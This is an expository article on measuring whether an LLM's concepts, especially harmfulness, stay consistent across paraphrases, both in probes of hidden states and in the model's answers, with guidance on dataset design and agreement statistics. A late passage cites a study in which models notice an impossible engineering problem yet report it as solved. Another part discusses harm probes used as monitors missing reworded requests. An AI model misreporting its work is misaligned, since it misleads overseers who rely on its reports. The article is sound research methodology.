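# Measuring whether a concept is consistent inside a language model and in its behaviour

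## What it means for a concept to be consistent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues a text one fragment at a time. A concept here is any property of an input or situation that people can label and test, such as "harmful", "true" or "written by me". A context is the wording, format, topic, speaker or task in which the concept appears. Researchers often want to know whether an LLM has a given concept and whether it has the same concept in every context. For example, they might test whether a model that treats a request as harmful still does so when the request is reworded.

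Behavioural tests measure consistency in the model's answers, while probing measures it in the numbers from which the model computes those answers. Probing is part of what *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls concept-based interpretability, in which the researcher picks a concept first and then searches the network for something that corresponds to it. The two measurements can disagree, and interpreting a disagreement requires care about what each one measured.

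### From text to hidden states to an answer

The model cuts its input into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs into the thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. The model adds both results to the vector that was already there. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step as

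$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

where $h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. Information moves only forwards through the text, so the hidden state of a request's last token can hold information about the whole request, while the hidden state of its first word cannot. The choice of token matters more than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and that a few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that chat models add, they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse.

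At the top of the stack the model compares the last token's final hidden state $h$ with a vector $u_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h \cdot u_{y'})}$$

After "New Orleans is in", a language model should give the token "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. The system picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A refusal happens the same way, when the tokens that open it get a high probability.

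### What a probe does

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that predicts a concept's label from a hidden state. It never sees the text. A linear probe computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

which means that it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant. A score above zero counts as "concept present". The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score grows as a hidden state moves along it. To find $w$, a researcher collects hidden states for labelled examples and either fits a classifier to them or simply subtracts the average hidden state of the negative examples from that of the positive ones.

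The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three harmful requests score 4, 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and 0. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The constant $b$ shifts every score equally and cannot change their order, so *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) can leave it out and define the score as $w \cdot h$.

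A concept is decodable if a probe does well on examples it was not fitted to. A bad result is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from game records. Linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black stone or white stone" and 99% when they were "my stone or your stone". Other concepts do not lie along a line (some models arrange the days of the week in a circle). Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a concept's direction is well defined only for a stated model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. That seems right, though much of the literature they survey does not meet this standard.

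### One request in three wordings

A person who wants help breaking into a neighbour's house can ask how someone would do it, order the model to explain it, or request a story in which an old burglar teaches the method to an apprentice. Each version has a harmless counterpart, worded the same way, about a person locked out of their own home.

Behavioural consistency means that a model's answers agree with each other, whether or not they are right. A model that refuses all three burglary requests is consistent, and so is one that helps with all three.

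A model represents harm consistently if the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests differ in the same way across wordings. The hidden states for an order and a story will differ however the model represents harm. Suppose the hidden state has only two dimensions, with a harmful order at (2, 1) and its harmless partner at (0, 1). A linear probe with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -1$ gives them scores of +1 and −1. If the corresponding questions are at (2, 5) and (0, 5), the same probe still classifies them correctly, although the hidden states have moved a long way. But if the harmful story is at (0, 9) and the harmless one is at (2, 9), the probe gets both wrong. A new probe fitted to stories would separate them perfectly, so harm is decodable in every wording, but no single linear probe can classify all three pairs correctly.

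### Four ways the measurements can combine

| | Answers stable | Answers unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding stable | One direction separates harmful from harmless requests in all three wordings, and the model refuses every burglary request | One direction separates them in all three wordings, but the model refuses the order and writes the story |
| Encoding unstable | The model refuses every burglary request, but the direction found on orders fails on stories | The direction found on orders fails on stories, and the model refuses the order and writes the story |

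In practice, a model can encode a concept stably and still give unstable answers. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful requests to 16 models in several grammatical forms. Refusal varied with the form, but a harm probe fitted to one form scored about 70% both on that form and on the others. Guessing would score 50%, so the probe was stable but not very good, though the test was hard because the harmless prompts in the dataset were designed to look harmful.

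When the encoding looks unstable but the answers look stable, the model may have several narrow detectors, perhaps one for orders to commit crimes and another for crime in fiction, each of which leads to a refusal. The instability may instead come from the researcher's prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, looked for the direction that marks whether a model is being evaluated by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that resemble ordinary use. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Directions from different framings had a cosine of only 0.37. Noël presents this as a fact about the measuring method and leaves open what the models represent. A difference between a direction from one set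 of orders and a direction from one set of stories could likewise come from the prompts.

If the encoding and the answers are both unstable, the model may have learned something narrower than harm, such as "an order to commit a crime". If both are stable, the encoding still may not be what produces the answers. For example, all three burglary requests might contain the word "burglar", and the refusals might depend on that word alone.

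### Decodable, encoded alike, relied upon

The statement that a model "represents harm" can stand for any of three claims, which need different evidence:

- Harm is decodable: a probe can recover it from hidden states in some context.
- The model encodes harm in the same way across contexts: a probe from one context works in the others.
- The model relies on that encoding: changing it would change the output.

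As the toy example showed, harm can be decodable in every wording without a common encoding. Neither decodability nor a common encoding implies that the model relies on the information, since a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports a probable case of this in a small model. Reliance also doesn't require a common encoding, because the model could use one direction for harm in orders and another for harm in stories.

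Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to use probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, and to test those hypotheses with interventions, which alter the hidden states during a run to see how the output changes. This is hard to dispute for claims about what a model relies on, but it is too strict as a general rule. Someone who only wants to detect harmful requests can use a signal that the model doesn't use, provided that the signal remains reliable in new contexts.

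### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when a representation inside an LLM counts as a belief. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

| Standard | What it requires | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded values are mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer | Decodable |
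| Coherence | The decoded values fit together logically, survive rephrasing and extend to compound sentences | Encoded in the same way across wordings and logical forms |
| Uniformity | The same decoding method works across subjects, from cities to numbers | Encoded in the same way across subjects |
| Use | The model uses the representation, in the way one uses a belief, to determine its output | Relied upon |

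Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs so well. It cannot identify belief alone, because a test of accuracy needs sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and on such sentences truth coincides with many other properties, such as "accepted by scientists", "believed by most Westerners" or "easy to verify online". A probe that tracks one of these will score just as well. The two philosophers had already seen accurate probes that did not track truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell had trained accurate truth probes on datasets without negated sentences. On common facts, adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" lowered accuracy from over 80% to 40–60%, even when the probes had received some training on other negated sentences.

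Coherence can be tested without knowing the right answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a coherent representation should not mark both statements as true. In 2022, Burns and colleagues used this idea in a probing method that searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. But too many things are coherent. If each sentence is labelled by whether it is true in some imaginary world, exactly one of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" will be labelled true, and likewise for every other such pair, so the labels are logically consistent but can still be wrong about the actual world. Requiring accuracy as well rules out the more outlandish candidates, but it may not rule out "accepted by scientists", which matches truth almost exactly on a dataset of settled facts.

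Perfect coherence is too strict a requirement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact probabilistic coherence in the models it examined, and treats departures from it as something to study.

Researchers want a uniform probe because they could take it from subjects with known answers and use it on subjects without them. Herrmann and Levinstein count a reversed direction, like that of the stories above, as a different decoding method and therefore as a failure. They call the standard pragmatic and accept that what satisfies it will change as the tools improve. If a theory could predict that the truth of compound sentences appears in later layers, a method that used the right layer each time would still be uniform.

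To illustrate how to test whether a model uses a representation, they imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. An experimenter shifts the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. Such tests are harder for belief than for grammar. If an experimenter changes a noun from plural to singular inside the model, the next verb should change with it, but the effect of a belief depends on other factors, such as the speaker's goals. For example, accurate beliefs help an honest speaker and a liar equally, but the two will say different things.

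How well the four standards carry over from truth to other concepts depends on the concept. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to representations of emotion in LLMs. It finds the best support for use and partial support for coherence, but does not establish uniformity. Accuracy has no counterpart for emotion, since there is no fact for an emotion to get right. Harm falls between truth and emotion. People can label requests as harmful and often agree, but those labels depend more on judgement than labelling "Paris is in France" as true does.

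### Behaviour as the standard

All of this assumes that we should look for beliefs inside the model, but Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't assume this. Decision theorists derive a person's beliefs and desires from her preferences. If she prefers a bet that pays a dollar for rain to one that pays a dollar for snow, she thinks rain is more likely, and no one needs to examine her brain to establish this. On such an account, having the belief consists in behaving consistently.

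One practical reason to look inside an LLM is that researchers can inspect and edit its internal states at will. Its behaviour offers more limited evidence, because it consists of text, an LLM cannot collect on a bet, and it is unclear whether it has preferences. This limit applied more to earlier chat models than it does to systems that operate software over many steps. Access to internal states is still an advantage, at least for people who have the model's weights. Researchers can also combine the two kinds of evidence. *Believe It or Not* (2025) judges how deeply a model believes an implanted fact by how general and robust the belief is, together with the model's internal representations.

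The choice of standard matters most for a model that refuses all three burglary requests by separate internal routes. Judged by its behaviour on those requests, the model has a consistent concept of harm. Under the reasoning that Herrmann and Levinstein apply to truth, it tracks harm in some piecemeal sense but has no single representation of it. A monitor built on the direction found in orders would therefore miss harm in the stories.

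## Building test items that serve both measurements

Much of the work of measuring consistency goes into the test items. If a researcher takes orders from one dataset and stories from another, the two sets will differ in vocabulary, length and topic as well as in form. When a probe direction found in the orders then fails on the stories, the researcher can't tell which difference caused the failure.

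### Defining the concept

"Harmful" is too vague to label reliably. A researcher might first define a request as harmful if a competent answer would help someone injure other people or violate their rights. Borderline cases show what this definition leaves open. A burglary story helps a burglar only if the method in it works. An explanation of lock picks helps both burglars and locksmiths. A dangerous diet plan puts only the asker at risk. The researcher has to decide each case and write the decision into the definition.

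In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) refined definitions of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy by labelling examples. They drafted a definition of each concept, then asked an LLM for examples with and without the concept, without showing it the draft. Each researcher relabelled the examples alone, guided by the draft and by intuition. They then added features that their intuition relied on but the draft lacked, and removed features that turned out not to matter. After two or three rounds, they defined ambition as a character's desire to reach a goal or a higher status through effort, skill or courage.

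Four annotators then labelled 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy, and could flag any as borderline. Fleiss' kappa was 0.75 for both concepts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team dropped the doubtful examples and used the remaining 360 for ambition and 471 for envy to check an LLM classifier. It matched the human labels 98% and 93% of the time, respectively, and then labelled the full datasets. Only one annotator labelled the examples for investigation and democracy, so there is no agreement figure for those concepts.

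Dropping doubtful cases makes the labels cleaner but the test easier, and a model's judgments are probably least stable on those cases. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) ran a label check on their harm dataset that flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. They kept these pairs and recorded the flags. This approach seems better for consistency work, since the researcher can report results with and without the flagged items.

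### Matched pairs

A matched pair is a positive and a negative example that differ only in what decides the label. Abdelwahab and colleagues took sentences from old books as templates and had an LLM imitate each one twice. One template, in which a Miss Anstice wants some girls to understand something, became "I aim to reach a million followers this year" for ambition and "I need the followers to see this" for its absence. The classifier relabelled every example, and the team kept only pairs with opposite labels. They also searched for word stems such as "ambit" and "aspir" and removed pairs that mentioned the concept explicitly.

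The match is fairly loose, since only one of the two sentences contains a number and a deadline. Wu and Wei aimed for closer pairs. One harmful request in their dataset reads "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". But pairs this close are hard to produce in large numbers. The median pair differs by seven words, and only 15% differ by three or fewer.

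### Labels that can be guessed

Even a well-matched pair can contribute to leakage, where something other than the concept reveals the label. If "never" appears on the harmful side of thousands of pairs, a probe can score well by detecting "never". While Claude, Anthropic's LLM, was writing the pairs, Wu and Wei ran a program that counted the pairs in which a word appeared on only one side. Once a word's count for one side was 30 higher than for the other, the program listed it for use on the other side. This wasn't enough to balance "never", which by the end appeared only on the harmful side in 13,896 more pairs than only on the harmless side, out of about 520,000 pairs. A round of edits reduced the excess to 7,377.

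A researcher can check for leakage by training a classifier on superficial features alone and measuring how well it predicts the label. A bag-of-words classifier, for instance, uses which words occur but not their order. On the 14 public safety datasets where Wu and Wei could run one, it reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used only six features of an answer, which measure negation, hedging and length. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs a true and a false answer to each question, a classifier using these features identified the true answers with 69% accuracy without access to the question. On another benchmark, HaluEval QA, the same features gave an AUROC of 0.973, largely because the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

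Abdelwahab and colleagues trained a probe on the average of an example's token vectors before the first layer, when no token yet carries information about its neighbours. It detected ambition with 87% accuracy, compared with 91–92% for probes on the last token in the middle and final layers. So for short texts, vocabulary alone is enough to achieve most of the probe's accuracy. When they trained probes on shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. This is good evidence that the original probes weren't just fitting arbitrary labels, but it cannot rule out leakage from vocabulary, because shuffling also breaks the link between the label and any telltale word.

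They acknowledge several of these limits. They checked only samples of the pairs against the template, and subtle cues may remain. One LLM with one prompt wrote all the examples, so the test set resembles the training set more than new text would. The annotators were students, and some of the labels were quite subjective.

Researchers can reduce surface cues in test items by rewriting the items or deleting the worst pairs, but both methods have drawbacks. Wu and Wei rewrote items, but they also banned words such as "hack" and "steal" from harmful requests, which makes the requests less like many real ones. Namjoo and colleagues cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476, which lowered the AUROC of their six features to 0.528. They concede that negation is often appropriate in that dataset, since its questions are about common misconceptions. Telltale words in a harm dataset are not always flaws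 either, because people express harm through words. The useful figure is how much the probe outperforms the superficial classifier on the same items.

### A format confound

Suppose a dataset contains 100 harmful items, all instructions, and 100 safe items, all questions. The model's hidden state has two numbers. Harm adds 1 to the first, and being an instruction adds 3 to the second, so harmful instructions are at (1, 3) and safe questions are at (0, 0). Subtracting the safe average from the harmful average gives a probe with $w = (1, 3)$, and placing the boundary halfway between the two groups gives $b = -5$.

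| Item | Hidden state | Score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | (1, 3) | +5 | Harmful |
| Safe question | (0, 0) | −5 | Safe |
| Harmful question | (1, 0) | −4 | Safe |
| Safe instruction | (0, 3) | +4 | Harmful |

The probe classifies every item in the dataset correctly but gets both of the missing combinations wrong, even though the first number encodes harm perfectly. A behavioural test on the same dataset fails in the same way, because a model that refused every instruction and answered every question would appear to recognise harm without error. The two measurements would agree even though both were measuring grammar instead of harm.

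With equal numbers of all four kinds of item, the averages are (1, 1.5) for harmful items and (0, 1.5) for safe ones. Their difference is $w = (1, 0)$, which classifies all four kinds correctly. Real datasets are less tidy, but Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that harm probes trained on public datasets had picked up instruction patterns and trigger words.

### Four thousand prompts about harm

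The behavioural test and the probe need the same items. If a researcher measures answers on one set of requests and hidden states on another, a disagreement may only reflect a difference between the sets. With shared items, the researcher can also check whether the probe's score and the model's answer agree on each prompt. The prompts should be identical down to the token. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) lists an accidentally doubled start-of-text token among the mistakes that can change a probing result.

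A design for harm could start with 100 matched pairs of scenarios, ten pairs on each of ten topics. In one pair, someone wants to open the neighbours' back door while they are on holiday, or to open their own after losing the key. Each of the 200 scenarios appears as a request in five wordings: a question, an order, a request for a story, a casual message and a formal email. After the request comes a claim, either "Answering this would help someone do harm" or "Answering this would not help someone do harm". The model judges the claim in one of two formats, by writing "true" or "false" or by choosing a letter. In half the pairs on each topic A stands for "true", and in the other half B does. The total is

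$$200 \times 5 \times 2 \times 2 = 4{,}000 \text{ prompts}$$

| To isolate | Compare | Hold fixed | A consistent model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A harmful scenario with its partner (2,000 pairs of prompts) | Wording, claim, format | Opposite |
| Wording | Any two of the five wordings (8,000 pairs) | Scenario, claim, format | The same |
| Negation | The affirmed claim with the negated one (2,000 pairs) | Scenario, wording, format | Opposite |
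| Format | The word format with the letter format (2,000 pairs) | Scenario, wording, claim | The same, once letters are translated |
| Topic | One group of 400 prompts with another | Wordings, claims and formats, which are balanced in every group | Equally accurate |

The topic comparison is weaker than the others because scenarios on different topics also differ in difficulty.

Negation also makes "True" the right answer for half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, so a probe that only detects which answer the model is about to give cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

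A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at the end of the request is the same whichever claim and format follow. Reading the hidden state there gives 1,000 distinct states rather than 4,000, and these cannot show any effect of negation or format. Measuring those effects requires reading a later token, such as the last one in the prompt. The researcher can also give the model the 1,000 requests on their own to see which ones it refuses.

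### Splitting by scenario and by wording

Each scenario appears in 20 prompts. If the researcher assigns 80% of the prompts to training at random, about 15 of the other 19 versions of a test prompt's scenario will be in the training set, and the probe can do well by recognising details such as the neighbours' back door. All versions of a scenario, along with its partner, must therefore go in the same set, either training or test.

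Splitting partners between the training and test sets can also make a probe look worse than it is. Yen trained a probe to detect when a passage contradicts what the model has memorised, using two versions of each example, one with a conflict and one without. A random split by row often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. Each such test item was a near-copy of a training item with the opposite label, and accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance. Keeping both versions of each example in the same set raised it to 56%.

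The test wording also has to be new, or a good score may only mean that the probe works on the wordings used in training. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) applies both rules to probes for demographic markers, keeping pairs together and sharing no sentence context between training and test. In the harm design, one split would use 80 scenario pairs in four wordings (2,560 prompts) for training and the other 20 pairs in the fifth wording (160 prompts) for testing. That test excludes the remaining 1,280 prompts because they share either a scenario or a wording with the training set. Rotating the held-out pairs and wording eventually puts every prompt in a test set.

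The 4,000 prompts come from only 100 scenario pairs, so they are not independent observations. Error bars should come from resampling the pairs. Yen used claims from biographies and similarly resampled the people rather than the claims.

### Checking the paraphrases

If the story version of a scenario mistakenly makes the man at the back door the owner of the house, a model that judges harm perfectly will change its answer, as it should. Five wordings form ten pairs, four of which include the story, so the model's agreement with itself drops to 6 pairs out of 10. A model that really is swayed by wording might answer "true" to three versions and "false" to two, which gives agreement on 4 pairs out of 10. If the researcher replaces the two "false" versions with near-copies of one of the others, differing only by a comma, this model's score will probably rise to 10 out of 10.

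Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, screened their paraphrases for both problems. They discarded a paraphrase if the words it shared with the original made up 80% or more of the shorter text. An LLM then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and a second model checked that the two implied each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and confirmed 92–98% of them, depending on the dataset. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) gives annotators a stricter rule that is well suited to tests of harm: a paraphrase fails if it adds, removes or changes a key entity, relation or condition. "While they are on holiday" is such a condition. With only 1,000 requests, people could also label every wording for harm without seeing the original.

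LLM paraphrasers can also refuse to rewrite some items. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the paraphrasing model refused only 31 of 53,966 ordinary benchmark questions, typically over explicit or sensitive content. On a harm dataset, refusals would be more common and fall mainly on the harmful half, so the researcher should drop both scenarios in a pair whenever one is refused.

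Even when paraphrases preserve meaning, awkward wording and overlapping answer options can affect measured consistency. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found both problems in ParaRel, a benchmark of paraphrased factual prompts. Some templates were unidiomatic, such as "died at Edinburgh", and some answer lists contained both "Glasgow" and "Scotland", so a model could lose points for inconsistency after giving two compatible answers. Both flaws affected measured consistency in every model they tested.

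The choice among good paraphrases can also affect the result. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) repeatedly split sets of paraphrases into random halves and ranked stereotypes by each half. The two rankings correlated at only 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 would mean the same order. Five wordings of a burglary request are likewise a small sample, so a different five could give a different consistency score.

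## Scoring agreement across paraphrases

Once a model has answered the same question in several wordings, a researcher needs a number for how well the answers agree. The usual score compares the answers two at a time. With $n$ wordings there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the score is the share of pairs in which the answers match:

$$\text{pairwise agreement} = \frac{\text{number of matching pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

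ParaRel uses this score for factual prompts, and it works equally well for refusals or moral verdicts. The model described earlier answered "true" to three wordings of a burglary request and "false" to two. Its "true" answers form three matching pairs and its "false" answers form one, so four of the ten possible pairs match and the score is 0.40.

Another common score is the majority share, the proportion of wordings that received the most common answer. Here it is 3/5, or 0.60. With five wordings and two possible answers, this is the lowest possible majority share, even though it sounds like moderate agreement, because the most even split is three to two. The same split gives the lowest possible pairwise score, 0.40.

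The agreement score also depends on whether the same wording can be drawn twice. Faghih and colleagues allow this when they report the chance that two randomly drawn wordings get different answers. For the burglary request, their formula gives a disagreement of $1 - (0.6^2 + 0.4^2) = 0.48$, or an agreement of 0.52 instead of 0.40. The difference shrinks as the number of wordings grows.

The simplest measure is the share of questions that received more than one answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* gave 34 models the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, 15–30% of the questions received at least two different answers. This share rose with each added paraphrase, which the paper describes as a sign of growing confusion. But an extra wording can never reduce the number of different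 answers, so any model that isn't perfectly consistent would show some increase. The expected agreement between pairs of wordings doesn't depend on the number of wordings, as long as they all come from the same source.

### Models that always give the same answer

A model that answers A to everything gets a perfect score on all of these measures, and this happens in practice. In the 34-model study, the more consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more accurate among the larger ones (+0.79). The study suggests that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the questions, but acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the most consistent of them are also the least accurate.

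Its accuracy figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that four of the weakest models chose the same option number every time. These models come from three different families, but their accuracies match to two decimal places on each of the six benchmarks, always between 22% and 27%. This would be a strange coincidence unless they all chose the same option, in which case their accuracy would be the frequency with which that option is correct.

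The first remedy is to report accuracy next to agreement. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) deliberately keep the two separate. They test judges, which are LLMs that grade the output of other LLMs. A judge that grades every item wrongly, but in the same way under both wordings, gets a perfect 1.0 for agreement. That score is reasonable as a measure of the judge's stability, but it is not evidence that the judge understands what it is grading.

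A researcher can also check whether the model is responding to the item at all. In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) removed the subject from factual prompts, leaving templates such as "The official language of [blank] is [blank]". BERT-large, a 2018 language model that they had trained further on factual prompts, still produced the right answer 12.8% of the time. The equivalent test for harm would be to ask the model for a judgement without giving it a request to judge.

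### Requiring every wording to be right

A stricter remedy is to count an item as correct only if the model answers every wording correctly. Faghih and colleagues compared this score with ordinary accuracy for 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They used deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so that random sampling would not cause differences between paraphrases. For the factual questions, four LLM judges marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The results for two of the models were:

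| Model and benchmark | Original wording correct | At least one wording correct | Every wording correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% |

Average accuracy hides most of this disagreement. When Faghih and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1's original answer to each SimpleQA question with its most common answer across wordings, accuracy rose only from 38.3% to 38.4%. Yet 11.3% of the originally correct answers became wrong, and 7.2% of the others became right. Each group made up a little over 4% of all the questions, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

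Larger models were generally more consistent, and writing out reasoning before answering also helped. Qwen-3 32B answered 44.1% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in every wording when it didn't reason first and 69.8% when it did, though the second figure comes from a smaller set of questions.

Faghih and colleagues treat "at least one wording correct" as an estimate of what the model knows but can't reliably retrieve. They argue that a model is unlikely to guess the right answer when it can write anything. This argument doesn't apply to true-or-false questions, where a model that guesses at random has a 97% chance of getting at least one of five wordings right and a 3% chance of getting all five right.

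The every-wording score has its own weaknesses:

- It falls as wordings are added. If a model gets each wording right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer all five wordings correctly on 90% of items, but all twenty on only 67%. Comparisons between studies therefore need the same number of wordings.
- It doesn't always catch a constant answer. In the harm design described earlier, half of the claims are true, so a model that always writes "true" gets every wording right for half of them. Treating a claim and its negation as a single item reduces this model's score to zero.
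- It depends on the answer key. Yang and colleagues examined 50 of their model's errors about official languages and found that 21 were acceptable answers missing from the key, such as Finnish for the city of Turku.

### Correcting for chance

Two wordings can receive the same answer by luck, especially if the model strongly prefers one answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

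where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a model's answers to two wordings match on 80% of items, and under each wording 70% of its answers are "harmful" and 30% "harmless". If the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would still match on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ of the items. So

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = \frac{0.22}{0.42} \approx 0.52$$

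The model achieved about half of the agreement that was available beyond chance. If a model always gives the same answer, chance agreement is 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. Researchers should report the score as undefined in that case, because the data contain no information about whether the model can distinguish the items.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is rare. If 95% of the answers are "harmless", chance agreement is 0.905, and an observed agreement of 0.92 gives a kappa of only 0.16. If most of the test items really are harmless, some of that low value comes from the test set. A set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items largely avoids the problem, provided that the model's answers are also reasonably balanced. Bellibatlu and colleagues report kappa beside the raw agreement. Kappa doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that consistently swaps "harmful" and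 "harmless" would score 1.

### Chosen answers and answer probabilities

All of these scores use only the answer that the model gave. If a researcher has access to the model's probabilities, they can compare those instead. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of each answer $y$ under two wordings. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart.

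Comparing only the model's chosen answers can exaggerate small differences in probability and miss large changes in confidence. Suppose the probability of "true" is 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another. With deterministic decoding the model changes its answer, so the pair counts as a full disagreement, although the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.55, the model answers "true" both times, but the KL divergence is 0.54. KL divergence also depends on the order of comparison. In the second example, starting from the 0.55 wording gives 1.39 instead of 0.54. Researchers who want a single figure for a pair can average the two directions.

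Rank correlation compares how the model orders the possible answers, from most to least probable, under two wordings. It is useful when there are many candidates and the researcher cares about more than the top one. But it ignores the size of the differences in probability, so the correlation can be perfect even if the model strongly favours one answer under the first wording and rates all the answers almost equally under the second. When all the probabilities are nearly equal, tiny shifts can reorder the answers and make the model look very unstable.

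Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, found a case where paraphrasing changed models' answer probabilities but not their accuracy. They asked seven small models to sort sentences from medical abstracts, and paraphrases of those sentences, into four types of causal claim. Pythia-12B was right 23.1% of the time on both sets, slightly worse than guessing. But for the Pythia models, the entropy of the answer probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, was significantly higher on the paraphrases. The increase was probably small, since these models' average entropy was 1.32–1.34, close to the maximum of 1.39.

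Scores based on probability can mislead because a model may divide its probability between "True", "true" and "Yes", and a rewording can shift the balance without changing the meaning of the answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an argument by Hua and colleagues that much reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring by probability and from rigid matching of answers. A high probability also does not mean that an answer is correct. One of the seven models in the causal study, a version of Qwen, gave most of its answers a probability above 95% but was right 32.8% of the time.

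### Separating wording from sampling noise

Chat models usually choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can get different answers. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later run with the ordinary prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 at first and 9 later, so Opus 5's lead shrank from 16 problems to 3. If the later run had used a paraphrase, the drop would have looked like an effect of wording. Researchers should therefore repeat the original prompt during the same period as they test the paraphrases.

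Bellibatlu and colleagues run each of 25 judges on an item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. They then subtract the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings.

Suppose a model answers "true" with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other. Two runs of the first wording match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and one run of each wording matches with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. The average agreement on repeats minus the agreement across wordings is $(p-q)^2$. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, repeats match 70% of the time on average and different wordings match 66% of the time. The change in wording therefore accounts for only 4 points of the 34% disagreement, but a researcher who didn't run the repeats might attribute all of it to the wording.

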